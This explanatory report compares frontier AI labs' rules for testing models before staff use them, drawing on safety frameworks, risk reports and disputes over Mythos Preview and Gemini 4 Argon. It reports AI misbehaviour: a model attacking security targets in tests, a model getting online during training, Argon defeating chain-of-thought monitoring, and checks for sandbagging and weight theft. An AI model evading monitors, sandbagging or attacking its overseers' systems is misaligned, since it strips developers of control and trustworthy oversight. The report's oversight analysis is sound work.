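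A better defence is that the halt ends once OpenAI has specified the protections. The company listed some on the same day, including isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, stronger protection of the weights, and monitoring whenever Astra worked as an agent. But OpenAI still had not published a Critical standard that outsiders could compare with the list, and the update it had expected to make before any model reached Critical had not appeared.

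OpenAI had already paused some training that summer, before the Astra finding, because of the Hugging Face attack. For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for succeeding at tasks, on its latest models intended for deployment. This included some of Astra's training. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company reported that its largest planned reinforcement learning run and a significant number of other workloads were still on hold. It was moving safety and alignment research into the new, more secure environments first.

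According to the same post, Astra's status meant that from 7 August OpenAI required monitoring whenever the model ran with tools inside the company, including outside training and evaluation. Detectors look for signs of trouble inside the model as it produces each piece of text, and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. If an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

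OpenAI also promised to "evolve" the framework to cover safeguards across training and deployment. News outlets described a bigger change. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company was rewriting the entire framework.

OpenAI ended the uncertainty about Astra on 1 September, when it designated the model Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026). In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected web browser and combined them to run commands on the computer running it. It had also taken full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account. OpenAI still judged that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. It limited the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers at first, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) also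 reported.

The evidence most relevant to internal use was about Astra's behaviour. OpenAI recreated the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the Hugging Face attack and added tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those targets in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. This is a large improvement on a known failure, but Stein-Perlman considers this sort of behavioural evidence weak, and OpenAI itself cautioned that the figures describe test conditions. The company kept the monitoring in place, so it did not rely on these figures alone.

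OpenAI had restarted the large training run on 28 August, four days before it announced the designation. It said the new safety and security requirements were in place by then. If so, the order is consistent with the framework, which allows development to resume under suitable protections. None of OpenAI's posts from August and September gives the date employees first used Astra for real work, so outsiders cannot tell whether the cyber evaluations came first.

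### The three-stage review

OpenAI described a more orderly process in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November 2026. A model starts in research, where OpenAI trains, tests and uses it in sandboxes. It moves to internal deployment when employees use it for practical work, and then to external deployment. At each stage OpenAI evaluates the model and its safeguards, and the model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

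The review before internal deployment matters because employees may then give the model access to the wider internet, the workplace chat service Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. It trains frontier models without live internet access, and after one of them got online anyway in September, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The Control Room system can cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of a stop command. Once staff are using a model, the company depends more on the model's alignment and on live monitoring, and it monitors all internal deployments that involve tools.

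The review requirement goes well beyond version 2 of the framework, which requires misalignment safeguards only for models rated High in cyber capability, and only before large-scale use. The review comes before employees use a model for any practical work, and models rated High in biology or self-improvement would need one too.

There may still be a gap at the start, because OpenAI includes some "use" of models in the research stage. A model could conceivably do real research inside a sandbox before it passed the review for internal deployment. The post also leaves OpenAI some discretion over who checks the decision, since OpenAI says only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group.

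Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework appears to remain OpenAI's policy, as there was no sign by early December 2026 that the company had published a new one. OpenAI has a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* for its legal duties. The November post describes OpenAI's current practice, which the company can change without amending the Preparedness Framework. To amend that framework, OpenAI must submit the proposed change to the Safety Advisory Group for a recommendation, but leadership makes the decision.

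If OpenAI skipped the new review and gave staff a model that was High only in biology, it would depart from the process it described in November. It would still comply with version 2, provided it had run the required evaluations and put the security controls in place.

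## What must Anthropic do before its staff use a new model?

Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, does not require the company to test a model before its staff start using it. The company must publish an assessment of some internal models, but staff may have relied on them for months by then. Until February 2026, the policy required Anthropic to test its models at set intervals, whether or not it planned to release them.

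### Testing by growth and by the calendar

Under versions 1 and 2 of the policy, which applied from September 2023 to February 2026, Anthropic had to run a full round of dangerous-capability evaluations when a model had at least four times the "effective compute" of the last one it had fully tested. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms, so a company that doubles its hardware and trains twice as efficiently has reached a fourfold increase. Version 1 also required a full round every three months, to catch improvements in prompts, tools and fine-tuning. Version 2 extended this interval to six months in October 2024.

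Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) used estimates that the computing power behind frontier models was growing 4.2-fold a year and that better algorithms multiplied its effect by another 2.8 each year. Combined growth was therefore nearly twelvefold a year. At that pace a fourfold increase takes between six and seven months, so the two triggers would have been met about equally often.

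Anthropic extended the interval after missing a deadline. It had finished its latest evaluations three days late, according to Anthropic (2026), and its teams had used the extra days to get better results from the model. The company concluded that a three-month cycle encouraged rushed work. The same review found that some evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, which supports that conclusion. But the longer interval also doubled the time a model could go without a full test while the tools around it improved.

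Both triggers applied whether or not Anthropic released the model, and a model could reach the compute trigger in the middle of training. This went a long way towards what METR asked for in 2025. But neither trigger was tied to when staff began using the model. Anthropic aimed to finish the tests and decide how to respond within about a month. If a model passed the fourfold mark on 1 May and finished training on 10 May, staff could have used it for three weeks before the results arrived, and Anthropic would still have kept to its timetable. A model that fell short of the fourfold mark could skip the full tests unless six months had passed or the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, asked for them.

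One condition in version 2.2 might seem to close this gap, but it is better read as a limit on what Anthropic could keep doing with a model once it had the test results. The condition let Anthropic "deploy or store" a model if the model was far enough below the capability thresholds, or if the required safeguards were in place. It could also mean that tests had to come before staff use, since the company's deployment standards expressly covered employees as well as customers. But the condition applied to storing a model too, and Anthropic cannot test a model without storing it first.

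The standards for staff use were also lighter. Anthropic's first demanding threshold for weapons covered models that could significantly help someone with basic technical training make and use one. To release such a model publicly, the company had to show, by attacking its own safeguards, that outsiders were highly unlikely to get dangerous help from it consistently. For internal use, version 2 required access controls and monitoring instead.

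Another threshold, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, was more relevant to internal use. If a model reached it, Anthropic had to strengthen security and make a written case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own aims. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but that ruling it out with confidence was becoming hard and took more subjective judgement than the company liked. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway. Two weeks later, it replaced the whole policy.

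### Reports in place of tests

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the rewrite. Its evaluations had often left it unsure whether a model had passed a threshold. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were not strong enough to show that it was high. Governments had acted slowly, and some safeguards for future models might be impossible for one company to put in place alone. Anthropic also argued that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace. The rewrite therefore separated the steps Anthropic would take on its own from those it recommends to the whole industry. It also removed the fourfold and six-month triggers.

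These reasons justify looser promises about safeguards better than they justify dropping the testing schedule. An ambiguous result is a weak basis for halting development, but a company can still learn from one. If a close study takes a couple of weeks, as the Frontier Model Forum estimates, Anthropic would lose little ground to its competitors by doing one before its staff use the model.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February. Section 3.1 requires a risk report every three to six months, covering all of Anthropic's publicly deployed models. The report has to cover an internal model only if Anthropic determines that it could pose significant risks beyond those of the public models, or if the model is used for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

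If Anthropic publicly deploys a model between reports that is significantly more capable than those in the last report, it must publish a discussion of how the new model changes the analysis. If it determines that an internal model poses the significant extra risks described above, it must publish such a discussion within 30 days.

Suppose staff start using a model on 1 March. Anthropic studies it and concludes on 20 May that it poses significant extra risks. Anthropic can publish the discussion as late as 19 June, after 110 days of internal use, and still comply in full. If it had reached the same conclusion on 1 March, the discussion would have been due by 31 March. If it had concluded that the extra risks were not significant, it would not have had to publish a discussion.

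Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July and appears to be the newest version, contains a few other provisions that come closer to a requirement before use. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves "relevant" decisions about developing and deploying models, based on the company's risk assessments. Giving a new model to staff could well be such a decision, but Anthropic does not define which decisions are relevant or list any tests that must come first.

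If Anthropic decides to deploy a high-risk model internally between two risk reports, Section 3.3 requires the next report to explain how the company made the decision and whether it still looks reasonable. The prospect of being embarrassed by a careless decision may encourage more care at the time, but the review happens only after the decision has been made.

Under section 3.2, Anthropic must either keep its safeguards as described in its risk reports or report noteworthy changes. The August 2026 report describes a review before internal deployment. If that review counts as a safeguard, Anthropic could drop it but would have to report the change.

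The closest thing to a requirement before internal use is in an appendix about competitors. If Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, the company promises to delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled, plausibly because AI is doing the research. In July, Anthropic added that it would not count cases where AI tools only offset a slowdown from other causes.

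That promise would apply to a model that never left the company. But it takes effect only if the model reaches a very high level of capability and Anthropic is sure of its lead, which is rare in a close race. Below that level, Anthropic has promised less before internal use than OpenAI, whose framework requires misalignment safeguards before large-scale internal deployment of a model rated High in cybersecurity.

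### The dispute over Mythos Preview

Staff got an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February, the day version 3.0 took effect. In its first risk report, which accompanied the new policy, Anthropic focused on Claude Opus 4.6, which it called its most capable model. It added that it had used Opus 4.6 internally before releasing it, as with its other frontier models. Anthropic held an alignment review before giving Mythos Preview to staff, though version 3.0 did not require one. It published its assessment of the model's risks on 7 April, 42 days after internal use began.

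A forum post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, argued that the company had probably broken its own policy, though its author was unsure about the 30-day clause. Anthropic published the discussion on 7 April. It would have been due around 25 March if Anthropic had determined on the first day that the model posed significant extra risks. It was on time only if Anthropic made that determination on about 8 March or later, or never made it.

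The case for a breach relies mostly on Anthropic's own descriptions of the model. In the system card, a technical document published with the announcement, the company wrote that Mythos Preview could significantly affect its earlier risk assessment. It rated the risk from misaligned behaviour as very low, but higher than for previous models. Staff were also using the model extensively as an autonomous agent. The post includes an analysis by Claude Opus 4.6 that supports the claim of a breach more firmly than the author does. According to that analysis, Anthropic had described behaviour more worrying than anything it had reported for its public models.

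The author found some of this unconvincing. "Significant" might describe the size of the increase, and a small rise from a very low level might not qualify. Extensive use as an agent might also fall short of large-scale, fully autonomous research. A footnote limits the clause to risks "arising from the capability thresholds", which could mean either any risk of the kinds the thresholds cover or only the risks of a model near or past a threshold.

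Version 3.0 gave Anthropic no deadline for making the determination, so a clearer definition of "significant" would not have settled the matter. The author warned that without a deadline the clause could become a "get-out-of-jail-free card", and wanted Anthropic to decide before internal deployment, since the decision depends on evidence such as tests for sabotage. The post quotes Anthropic conceding that it had not known how risky the model was when it first deployed it internally. This admission supports Anthropic's claim to have complied, because it makes a late determination easier to believe. It is also the best argument for changing the rule, because the less Anthropic knows about a model when staff start using it, the later its duty to publish begins.

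The author thought the case was stronger under the clause on public deployment, which allows no 30-day delay. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview to a group of launch partners, several of whom had been using it for weeks by 7 April. That day it announced that more than 40 other organisations also had access, and it said it was publishing the risk assessment because of the duty that applies when it releases a significantly more capable model. The author argued that if a release to selected organisations was public enough to create this duty in April, so was the earlier release to the partners.

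One commenter replied that "public" naturally means that ordinary people can use the model, and that the passage in the system card might have been left over from an older document or from a plan for general release. On that reading, neither release created the duty, and Anthropic published more than it had to. That is a fair reading of the word, but it would also mean that giving a model to dozens of outside companies added no reporting duties to those that already applied to internal use, which is odd for a policy about catastrophic risk. Another commenter was tired of this kind of defence and thought that Anthropic should stop making ambiguous commitments if it did not want people to hold it to them.

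The author worried about what the missing weeks suggested, but did not think they had made the world much more dangerous. In the author's view, a company that plans to make much harder decisions under time pressure, with AI systems doing most of its research, should be able to follow its own short checklist.

### What the revisions changed

Anthropic had changed the disputed clause before it published the assessment. In version 3.1, which took effect on 2 April, it compared internal models with those in a previous risk report instead of with its public models. It did not list this among the version's main changes. The new wording could not clear the company of a breach, because the earliest possible deadline had passed a week earlier.

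Version 3.2, at the end of April, dealt with outside review. In version 3.3, on 26 May, Anthropic revised its rules for the analyses it must publish between risk reports, which it now calls off-cycle updates. In the changelog, Anthropic describes this as a refinement and does not mention the dispute. The present wording seems to date from version 3.3, since Anthropic listed no change to these rules for version 3.4.

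| Rule for internal models | Version 3.0 (February 2026) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Risks that count | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage, automated research | Misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research |
| Comparison | Anthropic's public models | All models whose risks of these kinds Anthropic has publicly analysed |
| Time to publish | 30 days after the determination | 30 days after the determination |
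| Time to make the determination | No limit | No limit |

The new wording settles one of the arguments about Mythos Preview. An internal model now requires a new analysis if its risks "significantly exceed" those of the earlier models, so Anthropic has to judge how much the risks have increased and cannot rely on their overall level being low. Anthropic also doesn't have to write a new analysis each time it starts using a model much like one it has already discussed, which seems reasonable.

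The narrower list of risks is harder to defend. If an internal model became far better at designing biological weapons but was no more likely to misbehave or to automate research, the off-cycle rule would not require Anthropic to publish anything, even though the model could still be stolen or misused by staff. Anthropic also left "public deployment" undefined, and it still has no deadline for deciding whether an internal model qualifies.

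In version 3.4, Anthropic added another delay. A risk report now describes the company's models as they stood on a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic said it wanted to hold these reports to a higher standard than its system cards, which was hard if staff had to keep adding last-minute developments. The extra time probably improves the reports. But if staff start using a model the day after the coverage date, Anthropic can leave it out of that report and wait up to six months to cover it in the next one, unless the off-cycle rule applies.

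### Model 2 and the August report

The second risk report was the first that Anthropic published under version 3.4. According to The Next Web, it came out on 14 August 2026 and covered the period up to 15 July, so the company used the whole 30 days allowed. A model that staff first used on 16 July could therefore have stayed out of the regular reports until mid-February 2027, about seven months later.

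The report covers Model 2, which staff use heavily and Anthropic does not plan to release. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 is one of many exploratory models it trains as part of its normal research. Since the report describes the company's models as of 15 July, staff had been using Model 2 for at least 30 days when the public learned of it. This is roughly how Anthropic designed the policy to work, and it is not evidence of a breach.

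Anthropic will not have to publish a system card for Model 2 unless it releases the model, so the risk report is unusually important. According to the summary in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic considers Model 2 somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5 and a noticeable improvement for internal work, but a smaller step than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. On a general capability index it is only 1.5 points ahead, which Mowshowitz equates with about a month of progress.

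Model 2 did much better on a measure of how far a model can substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, scoring 62.8% against 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic trained it for internal work and did not bother with the wider range of skills that the general index measures. That would fit the scores, but the newer Mythos 5 scored below Mythos Preview, so a difference of a few points on this measure may not mean much.

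If Mowshowitz is right, Model 2 is strongest at the work Anthropic keeps in-house, which makes it a clear example of what testing only before release would miss. Anthropic had to publish an off-cycle update about Model 2 only if it determined that the model's risks significantly exceeded those of Mythos 5 and the other models it had already analysed. The modest overall improvement suggests that Anthropic would say they did not. The August report includes Model 2, but this doesn't show whether an update was required, since Anthropic may include internal models voluntarily.

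In the August report, Anthropic raised its overall rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". According to Axios, the company attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. It was also less confident about Model 2 than about models in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests, in which a model attempts specific tasks, no longer detected improvements in ability. Requiring Anthropic to test before internal use would therefore achieve less now than in 2024, unless the company also develops harder tests.

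Mowshowitz had been sceptical of risk reports but changed his mind after reading this one. Anthropic had disclosed a good deal that it did not have to, some of it alarming. He counted that in the company's favour, provided it had not left out the worst, which outsiders have few ways to check. In discussing version 3.0, GovAI likewise welcomed the reports as a gain in transparency but noted that they still rely largely on what the company chooses to say about itself. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in the February report, but the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees Anthropic and can request an outside review, had not requested one for the August report.

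## What do Google DeepMind and other developers require before internal use?

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires the company to review its safeguards before staff use certain models for the riskiest kinds of internal work, but sets no such deadline for the tests that would show which models need the review. Version 3.1 replaced version 3.0 on 17 April. It was still the newest version in late September, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026).

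Google uses two kinds of capability threshold. A model at a critical capability level could contribute to severe harm if Google added no safeguards. A tracked capability level is lower and covers significant but not severe harm. At a critical level, Google has to write a safety case, which sets out, for others to examine, its argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. At a tracked level, it only has to judge that the risk is acceptable.

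| Level | Before high-risk internal deployment | Before external deployment | Security for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons (tracked) | No review of misuse safeguards | Risk judgement | Whatever Google judges adequate |
| The same weapons, cyberattacks or harmful manipulation (critical) | No review of misuse safeguards | Safety case | Level 2+ |
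| Stealth and situational awareness (tracked) | Risk judgement | Risk judgement | Whatever Google judges adequate |
| Acceleration of AI research (critical) | Safety case | Safety case | Level 3 |
| Automation of AI research (critical) | Safety case | Safety case | Level 4 |

The security levels follow a scale from RAND, a research organisation. Google's level 2+ adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. These levels are recommendations, and Google can use weaker security if, for example, it matches the security of other models with similar abilities.

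Security is also the only condition for continuing to develop a model that crosses a level during training. OpenAI, by contrast, has promised to halt development at its Critical threshold until it has specified suitable protections.

### When Google has to test

Google requires its main test, the critical capability assessment, before a new frontier model's first external deployment. It can give a small group of trusted outside testers access without the assessment if it judges that the risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a critical capability level.

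For later versions of the same model, Google runs a lighter check of measures such as benchmark scores when a round of post-training ends. It repeats the full assessment only if the model has improved in a way that could undermine the reasons for considering it safe enough. Under version 3.0 of Google's framework, any meaningful new capability or material gain in performance was enough to require a full assessment.

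Google says it manages risk throughout development, on various checkpoints, "as appropriate". This allows early testing but sets no fixed intervals like the ones Anthropic had until February 2026.

Suppose Google finishes a model in January, has researchers use it to automate experiments for the next model, and releases it in June. If the model is good enough at evading oversight to reach the stealth level, Google must judge the risk acceptable before the researchers start using it. But the assessment that would reveal this ability is not due until June. The most sensible reading is that Google must test in January, because otherwise it could not follow its own rule. However, the framework does not state this explicitly, and it sets no due date for the main assessment of a model that Google never releases.

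Google can't establish that a model has reached the acceleration level before staff use it, because the level is defined by the results of that use. The model must have "been used to accelerate AI development", and progress must have become substantially faster than in the past. Google can therefore use a safety case at this level to limit later uses of the model, but not the first. OpenAI's measure of how quickly one generation of models follows another has the same problem.

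Google treats its own rate of progress as good evidence of what a model can contribute to AI research, because it does not expect anyone to put much more effort into that research than it does itself. Tests for misuse, by contrast, have to be cautious because outsiders might work harder than Google's evaluators to get help with a weapon. Google's rate of progress is a reasonable measure, but the evidence comes too late for an internal-use gate. The automation level is more useful for that purpose, since it depends on whether a model *can* do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost. Evaluators could at least try to test that beforehand.

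### Which internal uses count

Google first extended its safety-case reviews to internal use in September 2025. Google DeepMind (2025) explained that large-scale internal deployments of models advanced at AI research can also pose risks. That month's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) had no glossary, and its summary of the rules gave no number of users or agents that makes a deployment "large scale".

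Version 3.1 dropped the phrase, and the safety-case requirement now applies to "high-risk" internal deployments, meaning uses by Google employees that could enable severe threats. Google's examples are "building internal security infrastructure or automating ML R&D" (machine learning research and development).

This is a better test than headcount, because three researchers can automate research by leaving a thousand agents running experiments overnight. The new wording is weaker for ordinary work done on a large scale. If ten thousand engineers let a model edit the code of Google's products, the model could do a great deal of damage by hiding flaws in that code, but this work resembles neither of Google's examples. Google would decide for itself whether to classify it as high-risk.

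The 2026 revision also made Google's rules on misalignment firmer. Version 3.0 described Google's approach to misaligned models as exploratory and set no conditions for accepting the risk. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) still used that description in November. Google must now periodically assess the risk from a model that reaches the stealth level, taking high-risk internal uses into account. If it finds the risk from internal use unacceptable, it has to add safeguards. It can also accept the risk without them if it considers the model very unlikely to have harmful tendencies. That conclusion would depend on alignment assessments, which are hard to trust if a model behaves better when it recognises a test.

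Google has loosened its misuse requirements, or at least made an exemption more explicit. Version 3.0 exempted "further development" from the requirement for misuse safeguards, and version 3.1 exempts internal deployment by name. Google says its baseline controls, such as background checks and access restrictions, effectively address the risk of employees misusing a model, but it publishes no evidence for this in the framework. The extra security at level 2+ can include dedicated insider-risk teams, but Google designed that level mainly to stop people from stealing or altering the weights. An employee could misuse the model without doing either, by asking it for help.

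The framework also gives the decision to "the appropriate governance function" without naming it, so it is hard to tell who at Google would refuse approval. The newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considered the revision an improvement overall but found the new section on governance thin and the framework still dependent on internal judgement. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, made a similar criticism in July in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven experts graded nine companies. The institute said it remained unclear which body inside Google could halt a deployment independently of the company's executives.

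### Gemini 4 Argon

On 26 August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) stated that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash had reached none of its tracked or critical levels. Five weeks later it gave a much more capable model, Gemini 4 Argon, to a limited group of cybersecurity partners.

In its safety report for Argon, Google said it could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, was approaching three of the company's levels. According to the extracts in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*, two were the critical levels for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (the latter because of biological information). The third was the stealth level, the only one of the three that can restrict internal use.

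Google's rules apply when a model has *reached* a level, so a narrow reading might have let Google treat Argon as still below the stealth threshold. Google did more than the rule strictly required. It built a system to monitor Argon's actions as an agent and broadly assessed how its models might escape human control. Mowshowitz, who often criticizes such reports, thought the practical decisions of all three leading companies had seemed reasonable so far. He added that broad assessments of this kind fail completely if the people in charge are only putting on a show of safety.

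Google's framework lists several possible protections for a model at the stealth level, including limits on its tools and access, auditing and alignment training. Its example for internal use at that level is monitoring the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, which Google considers one of its most effective techniques. But Mowshowitz reads the report as showing that Argon can often defeat such monitoring when it has a motive to, though it then does worse on hard tasks. The monitoring is therefore most dependable on work too hard for the model to do while hiding its reasoning. It is less dependable on easier work, where a single bad change to a security system might still matter. Google also monitors the model's actions, which helps, but the company would be unwise to treat a clean chain of thought as sufficient grounds for a high-risk internal deployment.

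Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also says that the company found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its own AI research, though models were automating some parts of it, with people still involved. If that finding is right, the acceleration level did not require a safety case for Argon.

The misuse exemption had a more visible effect. Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, said that trusted defenders and Google's internal teams would get Argon "without cyber guardrails", according to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet*. Google had to judge the remaining risk acceptable for the outside defenders, and could take into account how small the group was. The framework required no such judgement about misuse for Google's own staff, even though Google couldn't rule out that the unprotected model was close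 to its critical level for cyberattacks. Security engineers have good reasons to use a model that will attack software on request, since they need to find flaws before criminals do, but those reasons don't justify an exemption that covers every employee.

The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon* reported that Google's engineers were already using Argon for daily work by its limited release on 30 September. They used it to debug software, move large bodies of code between systems and design algorithms. In one demonstration, a team of Argon agents found and applied changes to memory use across Google's data centres that freed more than 300 tebibytes. It is debatable whether this was a high-risk internal deployment. The agents were altering infrastructure that much of the company depends on, but the work involved neither security infrastructure nor AI research.

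The safety report is dated October, after this work had begun. Google may well have run the tests much earlier, since companies usually publish results some time after they get them. But the launch coverage gives no start date for internal use, so outsiders can't check whether Google assessed the stealth level before or after its engineers began to rely on the model.

### Meta, SpaceXAI, Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA

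For the other large American developers, the broadest comparison is METR's from December 2025, which checked twelve policies for nine common elements. Nine of the policies cover when or how often to test, and eight set conditions for halting development. Internal use is not one of the nine elements, even though METR had argued at the start of that year that testing before release was not enough. A "yes" in the first column below therefore means that a policy covers the timing of tests, not that the company has to test before its staff use a model.

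| Developer (policy as of December 2025) | Timing or frequency of tests | Conditions for halting deployment | Conditions for halting development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | No | Yes | No |
| NVIDIA | No | No | Yes |

The last column matters most for internal use because a promise to halt only deployment may not cover a model that stays inside the company, depending on how the company defines deployment. A promise to halt development applies whether the model is inside the company or released.

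Microsoft comes closest to requiring early tests, because two of its three screenings take place by the end of pretraining, before staff could make much use of a model. Its policy also covers advanced autonomy, including the ability to do AI research, which is one of the abilities most relevant to internal use. But the two early screenings miss skills that a model gains in later training. The third is required before deployment, so it must precede internal use only if Microsoft counts giving staff a model as deployment.

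Meta made what looked like a stronger promise, to stop development if a model reached its critical threshold and the company could not reduce the risk. However, the December version of its policy covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons, so a model that deceived its developers or took over their research would not have triggered the promise. By July 2026, Meta had added provisions on loss of control, according to the Future of Life Institute. The same report listed Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as companies that had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally. Meta's "yes" in the last column may therefore reflect a weaker commitment than it did in December, although its policy now covers more of the dangers that arise inside a company.

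Amazon's policy covers automated AI research, but METR found no condition in it for halting development. When tests show that a model has crossed a critical threshold, "the development team will apply appropriate safeguards". These safeguards could protect staff if Amazon tested early and applied them immediately.

xAI relies heavily on numerical benchmarks, and describes its thresholds and procedures as ones it "may utilize". METR credited it with a condition for halting deployment, but the Future of Life Institute later found no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a decision about deployment, and concluded that the thresholds were effectively non-binding. The institute also noted that xAI had no test data on AI research. A company in that position would have little basis for deciding whether its own researchers could safely use a new model.

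NVIDIA judges risk by a model's abilities, intended use and degree of autonomy together, and METR did not find the usual kind of capability thresholds in NVIDIA's policy. In principle this approach suits internal use well, because the same model can be harmless as a coding assistant and dangerous as an unsupervised agent. But METR also found no rule about when NVIDIA has to assess a model's risk.

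DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, the leading Chinese developers in the institute's 2026 index, had not published a policy to compare. The institute's reviewers credited Z.ai with some protection against threats from internal deployment, but called its practice of leaving the largest risks to government guidance "complete passivity".

On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Meta, xAI and NVIDIA signed a White House accord with leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord calls on companies to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training as well as deployment, and to have an independent outsider check whether their controls work. Monitoring during training would produce some evidence before staff use a model, but the accord is voluntary,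 and monitoring a model is a weaker commitment than withholding it from staff until the test results are in.

### What companies say about their own practice

The Future of Life Institute has also asked companies directly about internal use. Its 2025 survey accompanied an index of eight companies, and five of them took part: OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai, Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*).

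The Future of Life Institute published three companies' answers to a question about outside evaluations done before deployment: "were these performed before or after broad internal deployment?" One company said before, another said after, and the third said its outside tests of situational awareness, scheming and cyberattacks had all come before. The companies' practices differed, so there was no industry norm. The company that answered "after" may still have run its own tests earlier, since the question covered only outside tests.

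The next question, "What level of safety testing does your company require for broad internal deployment" of frontier models, again received three answers. One company had no formal risk-management requirements for internal deployments, and another required the same effort for internal and external deployments. OpenAI wrote its own answer about the safeguards it would need during development if a model reached, or looked likely to reach, its Critical threshold.

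A third question listed possible safeguards for internal use. Two companies said they restricted helpful-only models to staff who applied with a legitimate research need, and gave them access only for a limited time. One also had protections against misuse while the model was running, and the other kept logs of all staff prompts and model responses for at least 30 days. A third company replied that its safeguards varied with the product and the kind of harm, and a fourth referred to its previous answer. None ticked the option for analysing all internal use for abnormal activity, or the option for live monitoring that could change suspicious outputs.

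An answer such as "no formal requirements" is fairly believable, because a company gains nothing by inventing it. "The same effort" is harder to interpret, because a company could truthfully say it whether it does very little or a great deal before each kind of deployment.

OpenAI's survey answer left out the misalignment safeguards that its policy requires for models with High cyber capability. Those safeguards were later at the centre of the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. Anyone who relied on the survey would have missed the company's most specific rule about internal use, though the omission doesn't prove that OpenAI was ignoring the rule.

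Companies also choose whether to answer. Five of the nine companies in the index responded in 2026, the same number as before, but Meta had joined the respondents and xAI had dropped out. The overall pattern of answers could therefore differ between the two years even if no company changed its practice.

In 2026, the institute advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use. The advice drew on evidence up to 3 June, more than five months before OpenAI described its new review for models moving into internal use. That review would largely meet the recommendation if OpenAI carries it out as described.

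## What have checks before internal use caught and missed?

In February 2026, Anthropic spent 24 hours reviewing an early version of Claude Mythos Preview before opening it to wide internal use. This is the best-documented check of its kind. The model passed, but Anthropic later found that the review had missed the model's most worrying behaviour.

### The 24-hour review of Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports that the company had let staff use earlier models, including as coding agents, as soon as tests during training suggested that a version was ready. Mythos Preview improved so much during training that, before staff connected it to internal systems, the company wanted some assurance that it would not damage them.

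During the 24 hours, Anthropic kept the model out of Claude Code and its other agent tools and let only a small group test it. Specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. An automated investigator tested the model in many invented scenarios, and the team repeated these tests while suppressing the model's awareness of being tested. The team also replayed a week of real requests to Anthropic's coding agents to see how the new model would respond, and reviewed the model's recent behaviour in training.

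The team also checked whether the model was underperforming on purpose in dangerous-capability evaluations, how well it could evade safeguards, and how much it could work out without writing down its reasoning. Security specialists tried to get it to steal its own weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys. The team then combined the results into one recommendation, which Anthropic's research leaders reviewed before they lifted the block.

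The team found no evidence of coherent hidden goals and recommended going ahead. The model refused to help steal the weights or the keys, even under pressure. In one test, it told the user about a malicious instruction in its system prompt instead of following it.

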